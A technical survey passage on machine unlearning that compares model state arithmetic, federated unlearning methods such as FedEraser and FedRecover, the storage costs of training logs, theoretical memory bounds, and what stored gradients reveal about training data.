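|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 billion | 0.78 | 0.31 | 0.64 | 56.38 |
| 2,207 billion | 0.76 | 0.40 | 0.85 | 74.05 |
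| 3,691 billion | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.85 | 27.63 |
| 3,859 billion | 0.82 | 0.45 | 0.83 | 23.45 |
| About 4 trillion (just before) | 0.84 | 0.42 | 0.82 | 14.67 |

A gap of a few hundred billion tokens made almost no difference on TOFU. Using the earliest checkpoint did substantial damage on TOFU, and using either of the two earliest caused severe over-forgetting on MUSE-Books. The University of Maryland's *UMD Team Develops Precise Undo Button for AI Memory* reports that the technique remained effective with checkpoints from very early in training. That matches the RESTOR results but overstates those on TOFU and MUSE-Books. Rezaei and colleagues suggest that misinformation produces an unusually distinctive forget vector, which would survive a longer gap.

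In all these tests, the forget set came at the end of training, where subtraction should work best. Rezaei and colleagues defend this choice as the hardest case, citing *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, which found that models are slowest to unlearn the data they saw last. But that result concerns gradient ascent and similar methods, not subtraction.

They therefore also fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on TOFU and then on about 20 million tokens of web text. Before any unlearning, the web text training alone raised the forgetting score from 0.05 to 0.48. MSA with the instruction-trained checkpoint from before TOFU reached 0.83 for forgetting, the same as the retrained model, and 0.45 for recovery. With a checkpoint from after TOFU but before the web text, it reached 0.73 and 0.37. The difference was larger on TOFU's own statistical test, which gives a value near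 1 when it detects no difference between the unlearned and retrained models, and a tiny value when they clearly differ. The earlier checkpoint scored 0.70 and the later one about $10^{-9}$. However, 20 million tokens is very little compared with the trillions used in pretraining.

Another experiment repeated the forget set by training on TOFU, then web text, then TOFU again.

| Checkpoint used | Forgetting | Recovery | Retention | Statistical test |
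|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any TOFU | 0.76 | 0.38 | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| After the first TOFU stage | 0.67 | 0.31 | 0.71 | $7 \times 10^{-10}$ |
| After the web text | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.89 | $2 \times 10^{-5}$ |
| Final model | 0.67 | 0.30 | 0.81 | $3 \times 10^{-9}$ |

The checkpoint should therefore come from before the first exposure, not just before the latest one. Popular text recurs throughout web-scale pretraining data, so a clean checkpoint may have to be very old, and very old checkpoints gave the worst results.

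### Refinements from 2026

Cai, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Per-parameter Task Arithmetic for Unlearning in Large Language Models*, studied the same subtraction without a retain vector, and found that it removes too much. When they looked at the 30 parameters that the subtraction raised most on TOFU, most of those changes also increased the loss on retained data. A smaller $\alpha$ would weaken useful and harmful changes alike, so they give each parameter its own weight:

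$$\frac{|g_f|}{|g_f| + |g_r|}$$

Here $g_f$ and $g_r$ are the parameter's gradients on the forget set and the retained set, taken at the old checkpoint. Gradients of 3 and 1 give a weight of 0.75, while gradients of 1 and 3 give 0.25. The weighted version consistently beat plain subtraction on TOFU and MUSE.

Tang, Tan and Khanna (2026), in *Unmerge*, reject the idea that the effects of joint training simply add up. They search each layer of the total change between the old checkpoint and the final model for a component that acts on the forget set's internal signals but hardly on those of the retained set. This works for a class or a topic but fails for a random selection of individual examples, whose signals look like those of other examples. MSA's tests also removed only coherent groups (authors, false claims, a series of books), so they don't show how well it would remove scattered, unrelated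 documents.

Repeated requests produce several vectors that have to be combined. *CATA* (2026) computes each request's vector from the same starting model and stores only its largest entries. When a new request arrives, it finds the dominant direction for each parameter across all the stored vectors.

Luong and Chen avoid training on the forget set altogether. They move the final model halfway back towards the old checkpoint and briefly retrain it on retained data. They treat whatever the retraining does not restore as an estimate of the forget set's contribution, and use it to set new target probabilities for the forgotten answers. On four measures of forgetting on TOFU, their models were on average 0.019 from the retrained model, while the next best method, NPO, was 0.071 away. They call MSA the closest relative of their method but did not include it among the eleven methods they compared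 against. Their method too needs a checkpoint from before the model was trained on the data, so it is unsuitable for pretraining data when no such checkpoint exists.

### Training the forgotten material back in

Some unlearning methods only hide knowledge, and a little further training brings it back. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) checks for this by unlearning a whole forget set, retraining on 80 percent of it, and testing the model on the other 20 percent. If the model can again answer questions about that 20 percent, the knowledge was probably still in the parameters. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), further training restored 27 percentage points of accuracy to a model that had unlearned hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge with RMU.

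*BLADE* (2026) retrains on the forget set and finds that its own method and a rival both do worse afterward, but a model that had never seen the data would also learn from it. Luong and Chen account for this by giving the same treatment to a model retrained without the data. They trained on half of the forgotten authors and asked about the other half. Their model stayed within 0.008 of that retrained model. With RMU, extraction strength, which measures how readily a model completes a memorized answer, rose from 0.029 to 0.195.

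Rezaei and colleagues did not run such a test on MSA. Subtracting an estimate of what the data taught might remove knowledge more thoroughly than disrupting internal signals does, but their benchmarks don't test this because they measure only how the model behaves immediately after the subtraction.

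## Withdrawing a participant's updates in federated learning

Federated learning trains one shared model on data that stays with its owners. Google, for example, uses it for next-word prediction in its Gboard phone keyboard, according to Cao, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *FedRecover*. A server sends the current model to the participants, or clients, which may be phones or hospitals. Each client trains the model on its own data and sends back only the change in the parameters. The server averages these changes, giving more weight to clients with more data, and adds the average to the model:

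$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, U_k^t$$

Here $U_k^t$ is client $k$'s update in round $t$, $n_k$ is its number of examples and $n$ is the total for all clients in the round.

Federated learning suits an update log because each client's updates arrive separately and the server knows who sent them. In ordinary training, each logged update mixes all the examples in a batch. If a client leaves, the server can pick out everything that client contributed. However, one phone's update still mixes all the data on that phone, so deleting a single message is no easier than in ordinary training.

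### Why the other clients' updates have to change

Suppose the shared model is a single number that starts at 0. In each round, every client moves it halfway towards the client's own value. Client A's value is 8, client B's is 2, and the two clients have equal weight.

| Round | Model before | A's update | B's update | Average | Model after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | +4 | +1 | +2.5 | 2.5 |
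| 2 | 2.5 | +2.75 | -0.25 | +1.25 | 3.75 |

If A leaves, retraining with B alone gives 1 after the first round and 1.5 after the second. Subtracting A's half of each average from 3.75 leaves only 0.375. Adding up B's stored updates at full weight gives 0.75, which is still too low. The remaining error comes from path dependence across participants' devices. B's second update is negative because A had already pulled the model past 2. Without A, it would have been +0.5.

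Waiting for a client's influence to fade doesn't work well either. Romandini, Mora and colleagues (2024), in *Federated Unlearning*, found that a shared model performs better on data from clients that took part in training, and that this advantage disappears very slowly after a client stops participating.

### FedEraser: old lengths and new directions

Liu, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Federated Unlearning*, proposed FedEraser, which rebuilds the model with the help of the remaining clients:

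1. During training, the server stores every client's update once every $\Delta t$ rounds.
2. To remove a client, the server goes back to the initial model. No client had influenced it, so the other clients' stored updates from the first round are clean and the server applies them unchanged.
3. For each later stored round, the remaining clients briefly train the rebuilt model on their own data and send new updates.
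4. The server gives each new update the length of the stored one, averages the results and adds the average to the model.

If $U_k^t$ is the stored update and $\hat U_k^t$ the new one, the calibrated update is

$$\tilde U_k^t = \lVert U_k^t \rVert_2 \, \frac{\hat U_k^t}{\lVert \hat U_k^t \rVert_2}$$

In the example, B's first update takes the model to 1. From there, B's new training gives an upward direction, and the step takes the stored length of 0.25, so the model ends at 1.25. The direction is now right, but the step is too short because its length still comes from the run that included A.

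A client that trains for half as long usually moves the model less far. Rescaling its update to the stored length restores the full step, so the shorter training saves time. Liu and colleagues stored updates from every second round and halved the local training, for an expected fourfold speed-up. They removed one of 20 clients on the Adult (census records), MNIST, Purchase and CIFAR-10 datasets.

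| Dataset | Retraining | FedEraser | Speed-up | Test accuracy, FedEraser | Gap to retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 169 s | 50 s | 3.4 | 85.3% | 0.8 points |
| MNIST | 1,080 s | 223 s | 4.8 | 98.6% | 0.5 points |
| Purchase | 375 s | 92 s | 4.1 | 94.3% | 0.6 points |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,010 s | 751 s | 4.0 | 56.2% | 0.5 points |

Adding up the stored updates without calibration took under a second but reached only 40.8 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10. A membership inference attack on the removed client's CIFAR-10 data had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.951 on the original model and 0.629 on FedEraser's model. The attack scored slightly higher on the retrained model than on FedEraser's.

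That result is less surprising than it looks because, apart from the stored lengths, FedEraser is a shortened retraining run without the departed client, so that client's data has little way to affect the new model. Liu and colleagues did not compare FedEraser with a retraining run that used half the rounds and half the local training but no stored lengths, so their experiments don't show how much the log helps.

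FedEraser performed much worse in a later test. *Not All Retained Clients Are Equal* (Nguyen and Pham, 2026) reports removing one of 64 clients from a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. When the clients' data differed moderately, FedEraser's accuracy on the retained data was 24.7 percent, compared with 86.9 percent after retraining. When the data differed greatly, it was 9.7 percent, compared with 55.3 percent. Nguyen and Pham were promoting their own method, and their communication figures suggest a harsh setting for FedEraser. Its rebuilding stage exchanged only about a tenth as much data as the original training, so it probably replayed about one round in ten, which is too few for a large network restarting from random parameters to learn much.

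### FedRecover: estimating what clients would have sent

Cao and colleagues designed FedRecover to repair models after poisoning attacks, in which malicious clients send harmful updates. The attackers have usually damaged the model by the time the server identifies them. FedRecover also restarts from the initial model, but for most rounds the server estimates the honest clients' updates instead of asking for them. Cao and colleagues suggest that the same procedure could remove an honest client who leaves and wants the model to forget its data.

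The server stores the shared model and every client's gradient from every round. Let $\bar w_t$ and $\bar g_k^t$ be the stored model and gradient, and $\hat w_t$ the rebuilt model. The estimate is

$$\hat g_k^t = \bar g_k^t + \tilde H_k^t\,(\hat w_t - \bar w_t)$$

where $\tilde H_k^t$ is an L-BFGS approximation of the client's Hessian, as in DeltaGrad. In the example, B's stored second update was $-0.25$. The rebuilt model is 1.5 lower than the original was at that point, and B's update rises by 0.5 for each unit the model falls, so the estimate is $-0.25 + 0.75 = 0.5$. The model ends at 1.5, the retrained value. Each client needs its own Hessian estimate. When Cao and colleagues tried a single estimate for all clients, the recovered model could be little better than guessing.

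Errors still build up, so the server requests exact updates from the clients in the first 20 rounds, every tenth round after that, and the last five. It also requests an exact update from a client if any entry of its estimated update is abnormally large. The server sets the threshold from the logged updates so that, in every original round, at most one in a million entries of the remaining clients' updates exceeded it.

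In the main example, 40 of 100 clients planted a backdoor in an MNIST classifier, and it worked every time. FedRecover and retraining both reduced its success rate to 1 percent, with a test error of 7 percent, but FedRecover needed 88 percent fewer client updates. Almost all of the updates it did need were part of its fixed schedule, which requires exact updates in 222 of 2,000 rounds and so limits the saving to 88.9 percent. In a similar backdoor test, every client's saving was between 88.5 and 88.9 percent. The saving was smaller when clients' data differed more, because abnormal estimates were more common.

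When the server only reapplied the honest clients' stored updates, the models performed close to the level of random guessing, a worse result than Liu and colleagues got from the same shortcut.

The 88 percent figure depends on how much data each client processes per round during retraining. By default, each client processed only one small batch, so retraining needed many rounds. When clients processed 50 batches per round, retraining took 35 percent less communication than FedRecover, but over 30 times as much computation on the clients' devices. FedRecover is therefore most useful where the devices are slow. It also moves work to the server. Jiang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Efficient and Certified Recovery from Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning*, measured 2.67 seconds per FedRecover round on MNIST, compared with 1.47 for retraining, and found its progress unstable in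 a run of only 40 rounds. Cao and colleagues' proof that the recovered model stays close to the retrained one requires a strongly convex loss, as DeltaGrad's guarantee does.

### Keeping less of the history

A full log grows with the number of clients, rounds and parameters. In an example from Cao and colleagues, the server would need about 100 terabytes to store the log if a million clients each took part in 100 rounds of training ResNet-20, a small image network.

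The simplest way to save storage is to store fewer rounds. FedEraser's default interval of 2 stores every second round, which halves the log, and an interval of 10 cuts it by 90 percent. Raising the interval from 1 to 10 lowered test accuracy on Adult by only 0.21 points and raised it on Purchase from 80.1 to 92.1 percent. On Purchase, accuracy on the removed client's data also rose, from 81.3 to 93.7 percent, and Liu and colleagues suspect that longer intervals leave some of the client's influence behind. But the model retrained without that client scored 95.2 percent on the same data, so the rebuilt model may just have become better at the task. The Purchase figures also fit poorly with the 94.3 percent reported for an interval of 2 in the main experiment. The longer interval saved less time than storage. On Adult, it cut rebuilding from 36.7 to 19.1 seconds, roughly a twofold speed-up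 rather than the twelvefold one the paper reports.

Jiang and colleagues' method, Crab, chooses what to store by importance. It divides training into stretches in which the loss falls by 10 percent. From each stretch it keeps the 60 percent of rounds in which the model changed most, and from each of those rounds the 70 percent of clients whose updates were closest in direction to the overall update. This should leave $0.6 \times 0.7 = 42$ percent of the log, though Jiang and colleagues did not measure the storage used. When half of 20 clients planted a backdoor on MNIST, Crab restored accuracy from 46.7 to 88.1 percent, about 5 points short of retraining. FedEraser with an interval of 2 stores almost as little, but Jiang and colleagues compared Crab with a version that stored every round, so they did not test whether choosing rounds by importance is better than storing them at regular intervals.

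Crab also saves time by restarting from the latest model that the attackers had not affected much. In runs of 40 rounds, this model usually came from round 5 to 7 when attackers were few and from round 2 or 3 when they made up half the clients. Restarting there may be acceptable after an attack, but a participant who asks for deletion would still have contributed to that model. The paper's "certified" bound compares Crab with retraining from the same model, so it does not account for that contribution. The proof adds up how far each run could have moved from that starting point.

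Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Federated Unlearning via Isolated and Coded Sharding*, move the log off the server. They divide the clients into isolated shards, as SISA does with examples, and then spread each shard's log over the clients with an error-correcting code. Suppose the logs of two shards are the numbers 3 and 5. The server draws the line that passes through 3 at position 1 and 5 at position 2, and gives three clients its values at positions 3, 4 and 5, which are 7, 9 and 11. It can then delete 3 and 5, because any two of the clients' values determine the line. With $S$ shards, the line becomes a curve that any $S$ correct values determine, and extra values let the server correct some wrong ones.

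In experiments with four shards of five clients, this reduced server storage by almost 98 percent compared with FedEraser, with accuracy comparable to retraining. Rebuilding took 65 to 67 percent less time than FedEraser on images and about 88 percent less on text, mainly because only one shard has to rebuild. But the clients now have to store data for the server, and each client's piece is as large as one shard's entire record. If 20 clients hold pieces for four shards, together they store five times as much as the original log.

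Recommender systems have a similar problem. *Federated Learning and Unlearning for Recommendation with Personalized Data Sharing* (2026) describes FRU, a method that keeps past gradients on each client's device and saves space by sampling the important ones. According to the paper, even this reduced history is a significant load for small devices.

FedEraser's formula would allow a much larger reduction in storage. After the first round, it uses only the length of each stored update, so the server could keep that single number instead of the update's thousands or millions of entries and still rebuild exactly the same model. Crab and the coded method calibrate with the same ratio of lengths, although Crab also needs whole updates to choose its restarting point. Storing only lengths wouldn't work for FedRecover, because its estimate starts from the complete stored gradient.

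### Bringing the remaining clients back

Even a server with a perfect log still needs the clients' help. In FedEraser, every remaining client has to train again for every stored round. FedRecover needs them less often, but in the 2,000-round example each honest client still has to be available at 222 points, in order. *A Survey on Federated Unlearning* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) lists the difficulty of recalling past clients among the main obstacles, since people replace their phones, leave the service or are offline.

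The server could continue without the clients it can't reach, but the result would then approximate a model trained without their data, which nobody asked to delete.

Nguyen and Pham accept that some clients won't return for retraining, and they choose which ones to ask. During training, their server keeps one summary per client: the average direction of its updates to the network's last layer, plus two numbers. For a ResNet-18 with ten classes, that is about 5,000 numbers, compared with 11 million for one full update, and the summary doesn't grow as training continues. After a deletion request, the server ranks the remaining clients, placing highest those whose updates agreed with the overall direction of training but differed from the departed client's. The top 25 of the 63 then train for 20 rounds.

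On CIFAR-10, the balanced version of this method reached 82.8 percent accuracy on retained data when the clients' data differed moderately, 4.1 points below retraining, and 54.5 percent when it differed greatly, 0.8 points below. To test the ranking, the researchers also chose clients in reverse order. This lowered accuracy by 13.4 points when the data differed greatly but by less than 1 point when it differed moderately, so the choice of clients matters mainly when their data is very uneven. The unlearning stage sent about a fifth as much data as the original training. The paper reports a 69 percent reduction in communication compared with retraining, but this figure is less informative because the retraining traffic corresponds to all 63 remaining clients taking part in every round, whereas the original training used 16.

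*Federated Unlearning Over Wireless Networks* (2026) still relies on recall. It stores updates at intervals, as FedEraser does, and has a base station coordinate the remaining users' calibration. By contrast, the survey *Federated Unlearning in Edge Networks* (2026) describes methods that complete the deletion on the server without contacting any users. These methods need accurate logs or statistics, and some work only if training was linear or stable enough.

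### When the server cannot see individual updates

The methods above assume that the server can read each client's update. But updates can leak information about the data behind them, as Romandini and colleagues point out, and secure aggregation hides them from the server. In a common version, each pair of clients agrees on a secret random number, which one client adds to its update and the other subtracts. If A and B agree on 70 in the first round of the example, A sends $4 + 70 = 74$ and B sends $1 - 70 = -69$. The server can add these to get the correct sum, 5, but cannot work out that A's update was 4.

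A log made under secure aggregation therefore contains only sums. The server can withdraw a whole round but not one client's part in it, a limitation similar to that of amnesiac unlearning. Under secure aggregation, the server lacks the individual client updates that the federated unlearning survey *SoK* lists as available to a server that performs unlearning.

FedRecover can't easily avoid the conflict, because the server needs each client's stored gradients to estimate that client's next one. Finding the attackers also often depends on comparing individual updates. Nguyen and Pham's summaries are small, but the server still needs access to each client's last-layer update to compute them.

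FedEraser could be adapted more easily. Each client could store the lengths of its own past updates and rescale its new update on the device before adding the secret numbers. The server needs only the weighted sum, so individual updates could stay hidden from it. For the first round, the client could keep its original update or compute it again from the initial model. However, the server would have to trust the lengths. A malicious client could claim a very large one and push the rebuilt model in any direction it chose. A client that has lost its record also can't take part in the calibration.

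The server can also divide clients into shards and run secure aggregation separately within each one. It then learns only each shard's sum, and when a client leaves, it can retrain that client's shard from the beginning without having seen any individual update. Larger shards hide each update better but require more retraining. With shards of five clients, as in Lin and colleagues' experiments, each update would be hidden among only four others.

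## What the stored record costs and what it exposes

A stored training history can be as small as one old copy of the model or thousands of times larger. The table gives its size for each method, where $p$ is the number of parameters, $T$ the number of training steps and $n$ the number of training examples. The last column gives the size for a ResNet-18 with 11.2 million parameters at 4 bytes each, trained for 10 epochs on 50,000 images in batches of 64. The model takes up 45 megabytes (MB), and training takes 7,820 updates.

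| Method | What the trainer stores | Numbers stored | ResNet-18 example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amnesiac unlearning | Every update | $Tp$ | 350 GB |
| DeltaGrad | Parameters and gradient at every step | $2Tp$ | 700 GB |
| Per-example corrections | One vector per example | $np$ | 2.2 TB |
| Single-gradient unlearning | The starting parameters | $p$ | 45 MB |
| SISA, $S$ shards and $R$ slices | One checkpoint per slice in each shard | $SRp$ | 45 GB (20 shards, 50 slices) |
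| Rollback and rewinding | $C$ checkpoints | $Cp$ | 0.45 GB (one per epoch) |
| Replay | A small log and $C$ checkpoints | $Cp$ plus the log | 0.46 GB |
| Model State Arithmetic (MSA) | One old checkpoint | $p$ | 45 MB |
| Federated logs, $K$ clients and $Q$ stored rounds | Each client's update in each stored round | $KQp$ | 90 GB (20 clients, 100 rounds) |

With Adam, each checkpoint is three times as large because its two running averages add $2p$ numbers. Most methods also need a list of which examples the trainer used at each step, which here takes only about 2 MB.

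If the images are 32 pixels square, like those in CIFAR-10, the full update log is more than 2,000 times as large as the training data. The trainer could recompute the log from the images, their order, the starting parameters and the random seeds, so storing it only saves computation. *Machine Unlearning via Algorithmic Stability* (2021) explicitly describes this tradeoff between storage and computation. After a deletion, its method checks whether it can keep the recorded run and recomputes if it can't. Without the intermediate models, the record contains only the batch lists and one model, but each failed check then requires retraining from the beginning.

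For a language model with 7 billion parameters, one update takes 14 GB at 2 bytes per parameter, so a million updates take 14,000 TB. A hundred checkpoints take 8.4 TB if each stores the parameters and Adam's two running averages at 4 bytes per value.

### The measured size of a replay log

Abdullah X measured the replay log, including the list of example identifiers, at 0.019 to 0.2 percent of the size of one checkpoint. These figures exclude the checkpoints saved during training, which replay also needs. The Pythia 160M run saved one every 250 steps, for a total of six including the starting checkpoint. If all six are the same size, they take up about 3.9 GB, compared with 1.3 MB for the log.

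The replay log for the 53-minute Pythia 2.8B run took 4.1 MB. Storing all 1,266 updates in full, at 2 bytes per parameter, would have taken 7 TB.

That log took up about 200 bytes per example. If the 7-billion-parameter model trained for a million steps of 1,000 text sequences each, it would process a billion sequences. At the same rate, its replay log would take up about 200 GB, making it about 70,000 times smaller than its update log.

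### Is storage cheaper than retraining?

Graves and colleagues acknowledge that an update log can be large, but argue that mass storage is cheap enough that keeping the log usually costs less than retraining from scratch. They also note that data holders have up to a month to act on an erasure request. A trainer could therefore collect a month's requests and retrain once, so the cost of a month of storage should be compared with the cost of one training run.

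The experiments used a small Amazon machine with one GPU. Around 2020, Amazon charged about $0.53 per hour for such a machine and $0.023 per GB per month for storage. At those prices, storing the ResNet-18's 350 GB log costs about $8 a month. Retraining for ten epochs should take roughly ten minutes and cost about nine cents. A month of storage therefore costs about 90 times as much as retraining, and no plausible change in prices would make storage the cheaper option.

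The comparison is closer for large language models. Prices vary by provider and contract, so these estimates use the same storage price and an assumed $2 per hour for a data-centre GPU that performs 400 trillion operations per second in practice. With batches of 4 million tokens, a million steps process 4 trillion tokens. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so retraining the 7-billion-parameter model would take about 117,000 GPU-hours and cost $233,000. Storing the 14 PB log would cost $322,000 a month.

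The size of the model and the length of training don't affect this ratio. If $B$ is the number of tokens in a batch, $s$ the monthly price of storing one byte and $c$ the price of one operation, then

$$\frac{\text{one month of storage}}{\text{one retraining run}} = \frac{2pT\,s}{6pBT\,c} = \frac{s}{3Bc}$$

Storing the log compares better with retraining when batches are larger, because each update then represents more computation. With batches of 16 million tokens, a month of storage would cost about a third as much as retraining. Archival storage, at around $0.001 per GB per month, would reduce the bill for the original log to $14,000, although retrieval can take hours. So the claim by Graves and colleagues can hold for large models trained in large batches, if the log is kept in cheap storage. But subtracting updates is still worse than retraining, because it does not produce the same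 model.

The trainer also has to write the log fast enough. Pythia 2.8B took 2.5 seconds per step, so saving every update would have meant writing 2.2 GB per second from a single GPU. At a disk speed of 1 GB per second, saving each update would take 5.5 seconds and make training more than twice as long. On 1,024 GPUs, the 7-billion-parameter run would last just under five days and produce 34 GB of updates per second.

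### Smaller records and what they give up

If the trainer logs only the batches that contain data at risk of deletion, how much storage this saves depends on how that data is spread across batches. Suppose 500 of the 50,000 images are at risk. Scattered at random, they affect 47 percent of the batches, and the log still takes 166 GB. If the trainer groups them instead, they fill 8 batches per epoch, and the log takes 3.6 GB. Either way, the trainer cannot use the log to remove data that was not in a logged batch.

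Gogineni and Nadimi instead store only part of each update. Before saving it, they set some of the entries in each layer to zero. They tried choosing the entries at random, by size within each layer, and by importance across the whole network. Random choice worked best when they removed a larger share from the early layers than from the later ones. On the OrganAMNIST scans, accuracy on the retained classes was 75 to 87 percent after subtraction, compared with 10 to 17 percent for full amnesiac unlearning.

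They say that pruning greatly reduces storage but report no measured saving. Zeros take up as much space as other numbers unless the trainer uses a compact format. If the trainer keeps only the largest 10 percent of entries, the log also has to record their positions. Using one bit per parameter to mark them, the log shrinks to about 13 percent of its original size. If the trainer keeps a random set of entries instead, the log doesn't need to store their positions, because the trainer can regenerate them from a seed.

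Pruning mainly the early layers may also save little storage. In ResNet-18, the last of the four main stages contains about three-quarters of the parameters, so removing 90 percent of the entries before that stage and 10 percent within it would still leave about 70 percent of the log. Whatever the forgotten examples contributed to the discarded entries stays in the model. The method therefore undoes less of the training, which may partly explain the better accuracy.

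Low-rank adapters reduce $p$ itself. In a 7-billion-parameter model with 32 layers, a trainer might adapt two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices per layer. LoRA at rank 8 represents the change to each matrix as the product of two thin matrices with 65,536 entries in total, instead of 16.8 million. That leaves 4.2 million trainable parameters, so a log of 10,000 fine-tuning steps takes 84 GB instead of 140 TB. The log covers only the fine-tuning data, and path dependence remains a problem. Also, because the two thin matrices are multiplied together, subtracting an old update from both does not remove a fixed amount from the model's weights.

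Saving fewer checkpoints usually costs more than it saves. With 100 checkpoints over a million steps, the trainer restarts on average 5,000 steps earlier than necessary, which is 0.5 percent of the run. With 10 checkpoints, the average is 5 percent. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the smaller set adds about $10,500 of computation per deletion and saves about $174 a month in storage. The extra checkpoints therefore pay for themselves if the trainer reruns training at least once every five years, unless requests are so scattered that every rerun starts near the beginning anyway.

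### How little memory could be enough

Unlearning requires keeping some information about the training data. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (Radić, Singhal and Sanyal, 2026) considers unlearning algorithms that receive only the trained model and the forget set. Suppose a model stores only the smallest positive example as its cutoff. Training on 3 and 5 gives a cutoff of 3, and so does training on 3 and 9. After 3 is deleted, the correct cutoff is 5 for the first dataset and 9 for the second. The algorithm receives the same model and forget set in both cases, so it cannot return the correct cutoff for both.

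The researchers turn this into a lower bound on $\varepsilon$, using a measure of indistinguishability related to the one in certified unlearning. If $N$ datasets produce the same model but require clearly different models after the same deletion, $\varepsilon$ must be at least about $\ln N$, provided the algorithm adds little noise. With 1,000 such datasets, the bound is about 6.9, whereas a perfect match would have an $\varepsilon$ of zero. For a hard-margin support vector machine, a classifier whose boundary depends only on the examples closest to it, the required models can be arbitrarily far apart. So no forget-only method that keeps this classifier useful can guarantee any fixed $\varepsilon$ for all datasets.

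Radić and colleagues also calculate how much a model would have to memorize to avoid the problem. When the cutoff learner is given 1,000 examples drawn from a million possible values, ordinary training keeps about 10 bits of information about them. To support up to 100 deletions, the model must keep on the order of 100 times as much.

This memory requirement depends on how the learner chooses its cutoff. *Ticketed Learning-Unlearning Schemes* (Ghazi, Kamath and colleagues, 2023) describes a learner that needs much less memory. It tries the middle value first and stops if that cutoff classifies every example correctly. Otherwise, it moves to the middle of the half that must contain a correct cutoff, and repeats. For a million possible values, it tries at most about 20 cutoffs and stores the number of mistakes each one made. When someone deletes examples, it subtracts their mistakes from these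 counts and returns the first cutoff whose count is now zero. This gives exactly the same result as retraining, because deleting examples can only make the search stop sooner.

Other simple tasks have no such shortcut. A point function returns "yes" for one value and "no" for all others. Suppose a learner has seen only "no" examples and assigns "yes" to the smallest value without one. If every value except the last has one or two "no" examples, deleting an example changes the learner's choice only if it was the only one for its value. The learner must therefore store, for each value, whether there were one or two. With a million possible values, this takes about a million bits, although the predictor needs only 20. Ghazi and colleagues prove that any exact scheme with a central memory needs space proportional to the number of possible values for this task.

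They get around this limit by giving each data contributor a small "ticket" to return with a deletion request. For example, a learner that tracks the smallest of the values 3, 5 and 9 stores only the 3. The ticket for 3 contains the next value, 5, and the ticket for 5 contains 9. If the contributors of 3 and 5 both leave, their tickets give the learner the new minimum, 9. More general tickets use a tree that repeatedly splits the examples in half. With eight examples, the ticket for example 5 contains summaries of example 6, of examples 7 and 8, and of examples 1 to 4, which together cover every other example.

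Tickets spread the storage instead of eliminating it, and someone who loses a ticket can no longer use the scheme. Ghazi and colleagues prove that the central memory and the tickets cannot both stay at a fixed size as the number of examples grows, although the growth is extremely slow for some simple tasks. Their schemes handle one deletion request after one round of training.

According to Radić and colleagues, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2025) derived a lower bound on memory from the eluder dimension of the set of possible predictors. The eluder dimension is roughly the length of the longest sequence of examples in which the earlier labels never determine the next one. The bound mainly concerns exact unlearning and also covers algorithms that keep extra information.

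None of these theorems gives a minimum for a particular neural network. They also don't show that a trainer needs a full update log, since the retained data and a replay log are enough for an exact result.

### What the record reveals

Stored gradients can reveal the examples that produced them. Consider a neuron that computes $z = w \cdot x + b$ from an input $x$. If the loss changes at rate $\delta$ as $z$ changes, the gradient is $\delta x$ for the weights and $\delta$ for the bias $b$. Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient gives $x$. For example, if the input is (3, 5) and $\delta = 0.2$, the weight gradients are 0.6 and 1.0 and the bias gradient is 0.2. Dividing the weight gradients by 0.2 returns 3 and 5. In the first layer of a network, $x$ is the training example itself. The same division works on a logged SGD update, because the learning rate cancels out.

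Training in batches gives some protection, because the division then yields a weighted average of the examples. But many networks have neurons that switch off for some inputs. If a neuron is active for only one example in the batch, the others add nothing to its gradient, and the division recovers that example exactly. A language model's update can also reveal which tokens the batch contained. The model's input layer has a row of parameters for each token, and if the output layer doesn't share these rows, plain SGD changes only the rows for tokens in the batch.

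When no formula gives the training example directly, an attacker can search for it by adjusting a made-up example until its gradient matches the recorded one. This requires the parameters at that step, which anyone with the final model and a full update log can recover. An attacker who already suspects that a document was in the data can compute its gradient and check whether the logged update points in a similar direction. Logs that record each example separately are the most exposed, because they don't mix in the gradients of other examples.

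An attacker who has the models from before and after a deletion can also subtract one from the other to obtain the sum of the withdrawn updates. Graves and colleagues assume that the attacker sees only the current model, not earlier published versions. Gogineni and Nadimi cite research showing that SISA is vulnerable to membership inference when an attacker can observe the model before and after a removal.

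With MSA, subtracting the unlearned model from the original gives the scaled forget vector, minus any retain vector the trainer added back. If the trainer used no retain vector and the old checkpoint is public, adding this difference to it approximately recreates a model trained only on the forgotten text. Open models with published checkpoints, such as OLMo, are therefore especially exposed.

The lists of examples are sensitive too. Identifiers make up 84 to 92 percent of Abdullah X's replay logs. Hashing a name or account number offers little protection if the possible values are easy to guess, because anyone can hash the candidates and compare. Abdullah X recommends pseudonyms that depend on a secret key, which prevent this test as long as the key stays secret. Rezaei and colleagues hope that developers will index when their models encountered particular information during training. MSA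 requires knowing when the data first appeared, but such an index would be another record of whose data the developer used. A log restricted to at-risk data also shows whom the trainer expected to object.

### Deleting the record after a request

The trainer has to delete more than the unwanted examples and their updates, because the rest of the record can reveal them. In the one-parameter example, the parameter started at 0 and moved halfway towards each data point, so training on 8, 2 and 6 produced updates of +4, -1 and +1.5. Suppose the trainer deletes only the 8 and its update. The next update, -1, moved the parameter halfway towards 2, so the parameter must have been 4 before it. The deleted update was therefore +4, which was half the distance from 0 to the deleted data point, so that point was 8.

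A backup of the old model would also reveal it, because subtracting the two remaining updates from 4.5 also leaves 4. A real network has many more unknowns, but the later updates still depend on the deleted ones.

| Method | What still contains deleted data | What is left for the next request |
|---|---|---|
| Amnesiac unlearning | The affected updates, with traces in all later ones | A log with traces, unless the trainer retrains |
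| DeltaGrad | Parameters and gradients from the first affected step on | A rebuilt history with small errors |
| Per-example corrections | The example's vector, with traces in the others | Less accurate vectors, unless the trainer recomputes them |
| SISA | The affected shard's checkpoints from the affected slice on | New checkpoints from retraining |
| Rollback and replay | Every checkpoint after the first affected step | New checkpoints from the rerun |
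| MSA | Later checkpoints, the forget vector and the copy trained on the forget set | Only the checkpoints from before the data |
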